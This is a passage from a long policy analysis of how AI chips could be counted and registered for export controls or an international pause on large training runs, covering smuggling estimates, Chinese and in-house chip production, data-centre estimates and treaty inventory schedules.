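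Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from both distributions, with more weight on diversion. The median of the result is still closer to the resale estimate, because both distributions have long upper tails that pull the average up. Averaging also produces a narrower interval than either method alone. That would be justified if the methods' errors were independent, but both methods use several of the same cases and much of the same journalism. If only one method were right and nobody knew which, the 90% interval would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

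The estimate is still useful because even its lower end, 290,000 H100e, is enough for four clusters of the 64,000 H100s needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The smuggled chips are also getting more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that their number rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their total computing power tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e as smugglers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

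### Megaspeed and the two kinds of error

According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. The reports also state that Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs on site. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for.

Megaspeed faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, but the gap does not prove them. Some of the GPUs could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not catalogue. Under Epoch AI's model, anywhere from zero to 50,000 could have gone to China. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a *New York Times* report that Lau and colleagues summarise. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department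 added the company to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

Suppose all 50,000 chips did go to China. A list of Nvidia's sales would still include each of them, perhaps with Megaspeed as the owner and a data centre in Malaysia as the location. Those entries would be wrong, so only about 63% of the Megaspeed entries would be correct, but no chip would be missing. A list of the AI chips in China, compiled from lawful imports and domestic production, would omit the 50,000 chips even if all its entries were correct.

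An inspector who asked to see ten Megaspeed chips picked at random from the sales list would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. To complete the list for China, the inspector would need evidence from inside the country, such as dealers' offers or a visit to the data centre that bought the chips.

Location tracking would make wrong entries easier to find, because a chip that stopped reporting its position would draw attention to its entry. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. But Eastland reports that on 30 November, Nvidia announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. Chips already smuggled to China would remain unlisted unless their new owners chose to run the software.

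Diversion does not change the number of chips in the world. Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 already includes the smuggled chips, so adding 660,000 for smuggling would count them twice. An estimate of China's computing power based on lawful imports and domestic production leaves out the smuggled chips, so they must be added. Licence approvals would be a poor substitute for either figure because they include chips that have not shipped and omit the smuggled ones.

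A chip in Malaysia that is rented to a Chinese company causes neither error. The sales list gives its location correctly, and the chip does not belong on a list of chips in China. But a limit on Chinese companies' total computing power has to cover it, and officials can identify it only through the data centre's customer records.

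## Domestic production and chips made for a firm's own use

Even complete American export records would omit an Ascend chip that Huawei sells in Shanghai or a TPU that Google installs in Nebraska, because the Ascend never leaves China and the TPU goes straight from the factory in Taiwan to an American data centre. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have made about 0.9 million H100e of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025.

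### How many AI chips China makes

The market-research firm IDC counts the AI chips that suppliers ship in China. Its total for 2025 was about 4 million, of which Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million, or 41%, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). IDC's newest figures cover the first half of 2026 and appear in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. In the table, the smaller companies' 2026 numbers are calculated from their market shares, and computing power per chip is calculated from ChinaTalk's totals.

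| Supplier | Chips, 2025 | Chips, first half of 2026 | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 678,000 | 0.15 (H20) |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 0.34 (910B) or 0.77 (910C) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 | 0.15 |
| AMD | 160,000 | not reported | 0.66 (MI308X) |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 | 0.26 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 | 0.13 |
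| Hygon | 83,000 | about 60,000 | 0.17 |

In 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.7 times as many chips in China as Huawei did, but Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power. This is because Nvidia's main legal product for China was the weakened H20, and it takes about five H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one Huawei 910C. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If all of Nvidia's 2.2 million chips had been H20s, they would have added only about 330,000 H100e.

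Applying the same conversion to every supplier raises the Chinese companies' share from 41% of the chips to about 60% of the computing power. But this result depends on which models made up Nvidia's 2.2 million chips. They can't all have been H20s if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese buyers got only about 1.5 million of those before the American ban of April 2025. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products its 2026 count covered or whether it included smuggled chips. If a tenth of Nvidia's 2025 chips had been B200s, at 2.5 H100e each, the Chinese share of computing power would fall to about 42%.

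An H20 reads about 25% more data per second from memory than a 910C, so in terms of memory speed, 2.2 million H20s would have more than three times the capacity of everything Huawei shipped that year.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The chips' total computing power would grow more slowly, to 880,000 H100e, because the new Ascend 950 has only about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Nvidia's output for the year would be about 23 million H100e. Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half to reach the forecast. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*, but shipped only about 100,000 in the first half.

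### What limits Chinese output

Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, for new dies. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to build up its finest patterns in several passes on older ones. Many of its dies have defects, and the losses rise steeply with the size of the die. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

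yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 12%.

Huawei probably made the Ascend 950's dies smaller to get more working dies from each wafer. Each 910C contains two dies of about 665 mm², and each 950 has two of about 400 mm². In Epoch AI's example, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get about 3.3 times as many working dies per wafer. It would still have to compete with Cambricon and the other Chinese designers for SMIC's production lines.

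A working die is of little use without memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been scarcer than dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, found that Chinese companies had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026, while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output has four parts:

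| Model | Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM.

### Why the forecasts disagree

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000. Huawei shipped nearly twice that many in six months, although the prediction about Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000. Their larger error was thinking that slower memory, a substitute for HBM, was unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory, and the chip handles the stage in which a model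 processes the user's prompt, when arithmetic speed matters more than memory speed.

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, up 136% from the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count, so DIGITIMES probably leaves out many weaker chips.

Estimates of market share are even further apart. The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of Chinese companies' share in 2026 from about 50% to nearly 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The investment bank Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8%. Jensen Huang said in May that it was zero, while IDC put it at 34% for the first half. Huang may have meant only official sales of data-centre chips, and IDC may include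 other Nvidia cards or smuggled chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That implies a gap of more than 200-fold, whereas Epoch AI estimates a gap of about 25-fold for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate rises to nearly 200-fold if Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, so much of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about foreign and substitute memory.

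Huawei's plans can also change quickly. In September it brought the release of its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the start of 2027 (Global Times, *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*, 2026).

Even a good forecast may be too rough for a pause. A 10% error in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be 88,000 H100e, more than the 64,000 needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

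### A Huawei data centre seen from above

Huawei has probably installed more than 100,000 Ascend chips at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the site's computing power from satellite images. Cottier and Bye identified the rooftop cooling units by type and size, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much electricity the computers inside could use. The buildings in the northern zone looked almost identical to the others but had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them. Four buildings with dense cooling could supply 286 megawatts to computers.

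Three of the four buildings were running by August. In some images the fans on the cooling towers had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning. To estimate the number of chips from the site's power, Cottier and Bye assumed that chips start running four months after they are sold, and that each building held the models Huawei had been selling at the time. This gave about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the fourth building will bring the site to about 104,000 H100e by late December.

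At half of peak speed, 81,000 H100e could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days, or between 166 and 650 days across the interval. Training on Ascends would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Even so, a pause with that limit would have to cover Horinger.

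The images are good evidence that the buildings use a lot of power, but the mix of chips comes from Epoch AI's sales estimates. Horinger therefore isn't an independent check on how many chips Huawei makes. Cottier and Bye do show that the result is plausible, since it is about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March.

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

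### Dies from Taiwan in Chinese chips

Many of the 910Cs at Horinger probably contain dies from Taiwan. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's total at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies and call the supply a violation of export controls. That is enough for about 2.9 million 910Bs, which use one die each, or 1.45 million 910Cs, which use two, before packaging losses. A teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

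Huawei's 910C is both an export and a domestic product, at different stages. Its dies were re-exports under the foreign direct product rule when they went from Taiwan to China. Each die performs about 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,400 by itself, well above the 4,800 threshold in entry 3A090. A company in China then packaged two dies with memory to make the finished 910C, which Huawei sold within the country.

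If officials add TSMC's dies to the output of Chinese packagers, they will count each of these 910Cs three times, as two dies and one chip. They could also miss the chip altogether if an export list records only a shipment of silicon to Sophgo and a list of Chinese-made chips excludes anything with foreign parts. Such an omission may be why the US Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's 2025 output was a quarter of Epoch AI's. The simplest solution is to count the finished chip once, at packaging, and record the origin of its dies in the same entry.

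A pause would cover the 910C wherever its dies were made, but someone assessing export controls needs to know where they were made, because a chip with TSMC dies is no evidence that SMIC can make another. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026. Until they run out, a registry of finished chips would miss stored dies that a packager could turn into working chips within months.

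### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

American companies also have AI chips that never appear in export records. Google held about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's AI computing power, mostly in TPUs. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI, while their total computing power doubled because Google was switching to faster models.

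Amazon's Trainium2 chips are concentrated at a few sites. Its data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI developer Anthropic uses, was the largest in the world in March 2026, with about 690,000 H100e according to Epoch AI. At half of peak speed, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 34 days. You et al. report that the site was built around Trainium2, so even a perfect list of exported chips would leave out the computing power there.

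In-house chips are also harder to count from outside. Nvidia's and Broadcom's revenues help outsiders estimate how many GPUs and TPUs they sell, but Amazon owns the company that designs Trainium, so there are no comparable sales. In January 2026, You and colleagues thought that two large Amazon sites held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and assumed that this was roughly half of the total. Amazon later said it had 1.4 million, which showed that their estimate was far too high.

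Companies other than the designers also use these chips. Anthropic rents both TPUs and Trainium chips, and Google has begun selling TPUs to outside buyers. A rented TPU stays in Google's building, so its registry entry needs no new owner or address. A sale may change both, and if the buyer is abroad, the chip can enter the export records for the first time.

Alibaba and Baidu design chips too, through T-Head and Kunlunxin. When either company uses its chips in its own Chinese data centres, the chips are both domestic and in-house.

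### Where the world's AI computing power is

Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production. Other figures for China are lower or higher because they cover different chips:

| Chips counted for China | Share of world computing power | Source |
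|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus those Chinese companies rent abroad | About 14% | ChinaTalk |

The lower two figures are more consistent than they look. The 5% would rise to about 9% if it included Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips and the roughly 200,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to the smaller Chinese designers. Most of the remaining difference from ChinaTalk's estimate comes from rented chips, which ChinaTalk puts at about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

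A complete registry of AI chips outside the United States, including those China made for itself, would therefore cover only about 28% of the world's AI computing power. The other 72% of the 20 million H100e that designers had sold by the end of 2025 is about 14 million H100e, enough for more than 200 clusters that could each reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A pause has to count the chips in the United States, although an export control can leave them out. China would have little reason to open its data centres to inspectors if the registry left out most of the world's computing power.

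### Starting the registry at the factory

If chips entered a registry when they were made, it would not matter whether the maker later exported them, sold them at home or kept them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tracing chips and critical components from production to the final user through a global registry. The records would have to come from three kinds of plant:

| Plant | What it would record | Main companies outside China | Companies in China |
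|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Design, number of wafers, working dies, recipient | TSMC | SMIC, Huawei's own factories |
| Memory maker | Number, type and capacity of memory units, recipient | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packager | Serial number of each finished chip, the dies and memory inside it, failures, recipient | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

The chip factory's records have to identify the design as well as the customer. A log of TSMC's customers would have shown Sophgo, but comparing the dies with known Huawei designs could have revealed that they were for Huawei. Memory makers would need to report more than HBM, since half of the chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 use other memory. That would be a much bigger task, because ordinary memory also goes into phones and laptops.

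The packager's record is the most useful, because it links the parts to a finished chip. Inspectors could check that

chips started = working chips + failed chips,

and compare the number started with deliveries of dies and memory. Suppose a packager starts a million 910Cs and declares that 20% failed, the rate Epoch AI assumes for Huawei. If only 10% really failed, the packager has 100,000 working chips that are not in the registry. They are worth about 77,000 H100e, again enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the scrap as well as the paperwork.

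The United States and its partners could require most of these records from plants in Taiwan, South Korea and America, but not from SMIC, CXMT or the Chinese packagers. Epoch AI's public data on logic wafers and advanced packaging comes only from TSMC's side of the industry, so it can't replace the missing Chinese records. A complete production registry needs China's consent, including permission for inspectors to enter the plants and check the records against what they find.

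China has a good reason to refuse, because records that reveal how many chips it makes would also reveal which shortages hold production back. Patel and colleagues identified CXMT's HBM as the main bottleneck and then urged Washington to tighten sanctions on the company. China would probably want a guarantee that nobody could use the registry this way, as well as equivalent access to American data centres and their suppliers' records.

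China's consent will become more necessary if its chip production grows. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, close to the world's stock at the end of 2025. If inspectors could not enter the plants, they would have to rely on outside evidence, such as the images of Horinger. The upper estimate of computing power there is almost four times the lower one.

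## Chips that existed before the registry began

A registry that starts at the factory lists only chips made after it opens. Suppose one opens on 1 January 2027. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, and if that stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026, about 50 million H100e will have left the factories before the registry opens. That is enough for about 780 clusters of 64,000 H100s, each able to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

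Governments have to choose between a rule on new chips and a rule on all chips in existence. A start date limits which chips are covered, just as a performance threshold does. A rule on new chips that starts on 1 January covers an H100 packaged that day but not an identical one packaged the day before.

The rule also has to specify whether its start date applies to when a chip is sold or when it starts running. Chips take about a quarter to go from sale to operation, and designers will sell roughly 11 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026 if growth continues. A rule that starts on 1 January 2027 would omit those chips if it went by sale date, but would cover most of them if it went by when they start running.

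Exempting old chips makes it harder to police new ones. If a manufacturer keeps making the same model after the start date, an inspector who finds an unlisted chip can't tell from the model name whether it is exempt or left the factory illegally. The inspector could find out from the serial number only if the manufacturer shared its production dates. If the registry covers old chips too, a missing entry is evidence of a violation.

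### Chips that China bought before a ban

Many advanced American chips are in China lawfully because they arrived before the United States restricted their sale. Each time it tightened its export controls, sales of at least one model stopped, but Chinese companies kept the chips they already had. The table totals Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates for the three main models that Nvidia made for China. The sales periods come mostly from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

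| Chip | Lawful sales to China | Estimated number | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 963,000 in 2024 alone | 144,000 |

These chips come to about 300,000 H100e. Using ChinaTalk's figure of 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025 raises the total to about 380,000, a little over half of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips.

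Under export controls, an H800 in Shanghai is lawful if it arrived before the ban and probably smuggled if it arrived afterwards, so its registry entry needs a delivery date. A compute pause has to cover the chip in either case, because a developer who controlled all the H800s and ran them at half of peak speed could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 200 days.

### How fast the old share falls

The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If this year's sales are s and sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year, last year's were s/2.5, those of the year before were s/2.5², and so on. The stock is then

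s + s/2.5 + s/2.5² + … = s/0.6.

A year later every term is 2.5 times as large, so the stock has also grown 2.5-fold. The chips that existed when the registry opened now make up 1/2.5 of it, or 40%. In general,

old share after t years = 1/2.5^t,

which gives 16% after two years and 6% after three.

This calculation assumes steady growth before and after the start date, no retirements, and a registry that captures every new chip. The assumption about past growth roughly fits the data. It implies that 60% of the stock is less than a year old, and Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025 put the share above half. The stock also grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, close to the predicted rate.

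Future growth is less certain. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The next table shows how the old share would change if growth slowed on the day the registry opened.

| Sales after the start date | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
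|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Grow 2-fold a year | 43% | 20% | 10% |
| Grow 1.5-fold a year | 47% | 26% | 16% |
| Stay at the rate of the start date | 52% | 35% | 27% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 2.5-fold growth, a registry that missed 5% of new chips would leave 11% of computing power unregistered after three years, compared with 6% if it missed none. The missed new chips would total about 37 million H100e, almost as much computing power as all the old chips.

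Old chips' share falls more slowly if officials count chips instead of computing power, because new chips are faster. The speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that holds across the industry, 2.5-fold growth in computing power requires only about 1.5-fold growth in the number of chips sold. Old chips would then be about 65% of all chips after one year and 27% after three. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, project about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. That is probably too high, because they apply a nine-month doubling time to the number of chips, while Epoch AI measured that doubling in computing power.

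### Why the amount hardly falls

The old chips amount to 50 million H100e in every row of the table, so their falling share doesn't help an inspector enforcing a fixed training limit. Better training methods make the problem worse by reducing the computation needed for a given ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

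A strict pause could also stop the share of chips that predate the registry from falling. Scher and colleagues would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor, and would let the treaty's governing council limit production elsewhere to what is needed for replacements and modest growth. As a fallback, they discuss banning new AI chips altogether, which would keep the old ones at 100% of the stock. The more tightly a pause restricts production, the more it depends on a good list of existing chips.

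The computing power of these chips falls only when they stop working or their owners scrap them. Epoch AI puts a typical service life at three to six years. Because most of the stock is young, retirements would be slow at first. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 84% of the old computing power would still be running three years after the start date. With a six-year life the figure would be 94%, and with a three-year life it would be zero.

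The longer lifespans look more plausible. According to the American think tank IFP, earlier generations were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years. Chips too slow for that work can still do other jobs. IFP also notes that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, even though Nvidia had been selling the newer Blackwells for about a year.

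A chip that its owner has written off to zero can still train a model. Investors disagree about how quickly chips lose value, but their disagreement is about company accounts. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry expects large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro thinks such fears are overstated.

Service life also depends on policy. Owners often replace a working chip because a newer one does the same job with less electricity. If a pause stopped production, they would have nothing to replace it with and would probably keep it running longer.

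### Taking an opening inventory

Once a registry is running, officials can update a site's total with a simple sum:

chips now = opening inventory + chips received − chips sent away − chips destroyed.

If the opening inventory omits 1,000 chips, every later total will be 1,000 too low, even if officials record every later movement correctly. They would have to reconstruct the opening inventory from old records, as the IAEA did for South Africa's uranium.

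Article V of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to find all its clusters above 16 H100e, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. For each cluster, the register would list the location, the type and number of chips, how they are connected, and serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

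The exception for missing identifiers is understandable for old hardware, but an owner with two unmarked servers could hide one and show inspectors the other at two sites a week apart. Inspectors could prevent this by attaching their own tags or by checking both sites on the same day.

Authorities would start their search for undeclared clusters with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Governments could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site. Appendix D of the treaty paper gives a schedule for finding clusters of each size. Its times to reach the ban assume that chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

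| Cluster size (H100e) | Registered by | Time to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 32 years |

Except in the top row, authorities would register each cluster at about the time it could first complete a forbidden training run, or slightly sooner. This timing makes the slow pace for small clusters easier to defend. But the treaty's limit on further training of existing models is only a tenth as high. A cluster of 100 H100s could exceed it in 12 days, almost three months before authorities would have to find the cluster under the schedule.

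The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's text. Article V gives countries 120 days to find every covered cluster, while Appendix D allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e. Perhaps owners are supposed to declare by the deadline and police then spend the rest of the two years looking for those who didn't, since under the appendix owners are expected to have reported all covered clusters by day 100. Even so, a register submitted on day 120 would probably be incomplete, and the treaty should allow for this.

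The delay would affect most clusters but only a small part of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues model cluster sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips, so authorities would register most chips quickly. Satellite images and electricity data are of no use for finding clusters below about 100 H100e, and the paper rates even inspections and sales records as only somewhat useful to domestic authorities looking for clusters of 16 H100e.

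The commentary on If Anyone Builds It suggests putting stages into the treaty itself, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100e and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would let inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous sites first, but would also give a government more time to hide smaller ones.

### Broken and resold chips

Owners could take working chips off the register by reporting them as broken. If they reported 2% of the 50 million H100e as broken in one year and nobody checked, about 1 million H100e could go missing, enough for 15 clusters of 64,000. Scher and colleagues would therefore count a broken chip as working until officials had certified its destruction. An owner could destroy chips only under supervision, by an approved method, and could not sell the parts without permission. Governments might buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repaired them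 for use at an unmonitored site.

These rules would complicate ordinary maintenance. A data centre that sends a faulty chip back to the manufacturer would presumably have to announce the transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. An exception for returns between registered companies would avoid much of this paperwork, provided the manufacturer confirmed which serial numbers it had received.

When a cloud company replaces 100,000 H100s, it may sell them to universities and small firms, which are much harder for an inspector to find. If it sold them in lots of 16, they could go to 6,250 buyers, none of whom would have a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues would forbid splitting a cluster to escape the rules, but ordinary resale could have the same effect without any intent to evade them.

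The treaty is unclear about sales of single chips. Article V requires notice and approval for "any planned transfer of AI chips", which seems to include the sale of one second-hand H100. According to the commentary, the drafters chose not to require formal registration of all such sales, and ask countries only to make a reasonable effort to monitor them. Recording each sale out of a declared facility would be a sensible compromise, since officials already know which chips are there.

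### Chips without tracking features

Future chips may be able to report their location or count their own operations, but most chips that existed before the registry began were not built to do this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counting would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work started now, the feature would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Most of today's chips would be out of use by then, but designers would have sold several more years' worth of chips without the feature.

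Some existing chips can support limited monitoring. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Some existing chips can also run location software, installed as an update. Scher and colleagues point out that owners can decline the update, although bundling it with security fixes would persuade some of them to install it.

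An opening inventory therefore has to rely on serial numbers, cameras, seals and site visits rather than signals from the chips. Those visits would also make it easier to add monitoring devices later. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit the devices in one to two years if officials already knew where the chips were.

### The case for starting now

Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, argues that governments should prepare for a possible pause before deciding whether they want one. Once chips have spread widely, this may be effectively irreversible. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips or put them in military data centres that they refuse to open.

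At that growth rate, if the registry opened at the start of 2028 instead of 2027, the opening stock would be about 125 million H100e instead of 50 million. Most of the extra 75 million would probably go to large data centres, which are easy to find later. The stronger reason to start early is that a smaller number of chips pass through resellers and smugglers each year, and the records that could identify their buyers may not survive.

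Starting with new chips would be fairly easy. Before the 2024 American election, the research organisation Convergence Analysis estimated that registration by manufacturers would need only two or three American companies to cooperate, since Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. That figure leaves out chips that companies such as Google make for themselves, so a registry for a pause would need more participants. Governments could also order sellers to keep their existing sales records, which would help with a later opening inventory and require nothing from owners.

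Tracking every later sale would be much more controversial. Convergence Analysis expected American allies to object to worldwide reporting as surveillance and an overreach of American power. It also warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security was badly underfunded.

### Small holders

The hardest chips to include are those held singly or in small groups. Suppose 1% of the opening stock, or 500,000 H100e, is in groups of 16 or fewer. Those chips would be in at least 31,000 places, and visiting them all would take far more work than inspecting the large sites.

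Privacy is a second objection. A central list of owners and addresses would show competitors which small companies are investing in AI and show thieves where to find chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each. It would also include people who have no plans to train a large model.

Export controls give officials little reason to register small holders inside the United States. For a pause, exempting small holders completely would have the same weakness as the IAEA's old exemption for states with little nuclear material, but a lighter requirement could avoid most of the burden of registration. Sellers could keep each buyer's name and the chips' serial numbers, and officials could request these records only when a chip turned up in an undeclared cluster or one buyer had accumulated more than 16 chips. The records would cover future sales, including second-hand sales by dealers, but not an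 old H100 that its owner never sells. Finding such a chip probably doesn't justify searching every office.

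## What one manufacturer's export registry can and cannot show

Nvidia's sales records are the obvious place to start a registry, because the company has sold about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Suppose Nvidia gave officials a list of every AI chip it has delivered to a buyer outside the United States since 1 January 2024, with serial numbers and first destinations, and inspectors confirmed that every entry was correct. The list would be valuable, but further checking could not make it a complete registry for a worldwide limit on AI training.

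### The argument

1. A registry is complete for a population only if every chip in that population has an entry.
2. To establish completeness, officials therefore need evidence of what is in the population from a source other than the registry.
3. Nvidia's export records have entries only for chips that Nvidia sold abroad during the period they cover.
4. A worldwide training limit also has to cover other makers' chips, the chips Nvidia sold inside the United States, and chips from before the records begin.
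5. An audit of Nvidia's export records therefore can't establish that a registry is complete for a worldwide limit.

Officials need outside evidence even to confirm that the list contains all of Nvidia's own exports. They could compare the list with Nvidia's accounts, but only roughly. Epoch AI puts the company's revenue from computing hardware at $102.3 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If officials misjudged the average price by 5%, they would be off by about $5 billion, the price of 200,000 H100s at $25,000 each. TSMC's packaging records would be a much better check if they included serial numbers.

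The export list also leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet delivered. At the end of 2025 the company's inventory was worth $21 billion, or about 30% of a recent quarter's sales, according to Epoch AI.

One manufacturer's export registry is clearly incomplete for a worldwide limit, since it omits other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs. The practical difficulty is that officials cannot tell from the registry how much is missing.

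### Two worlds with the same Nvidia records

If Nvidia sold the same chips to the same buyers, its export registry would be identical whether Huawei made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, the number the US Commerce Department gave, or 800,000, Epoch AI's best estimate.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's export records | Identical | Identical |
| Ascend chips made in 2025 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
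| Their computing power (H100e) | 132,000 | 528,000 |

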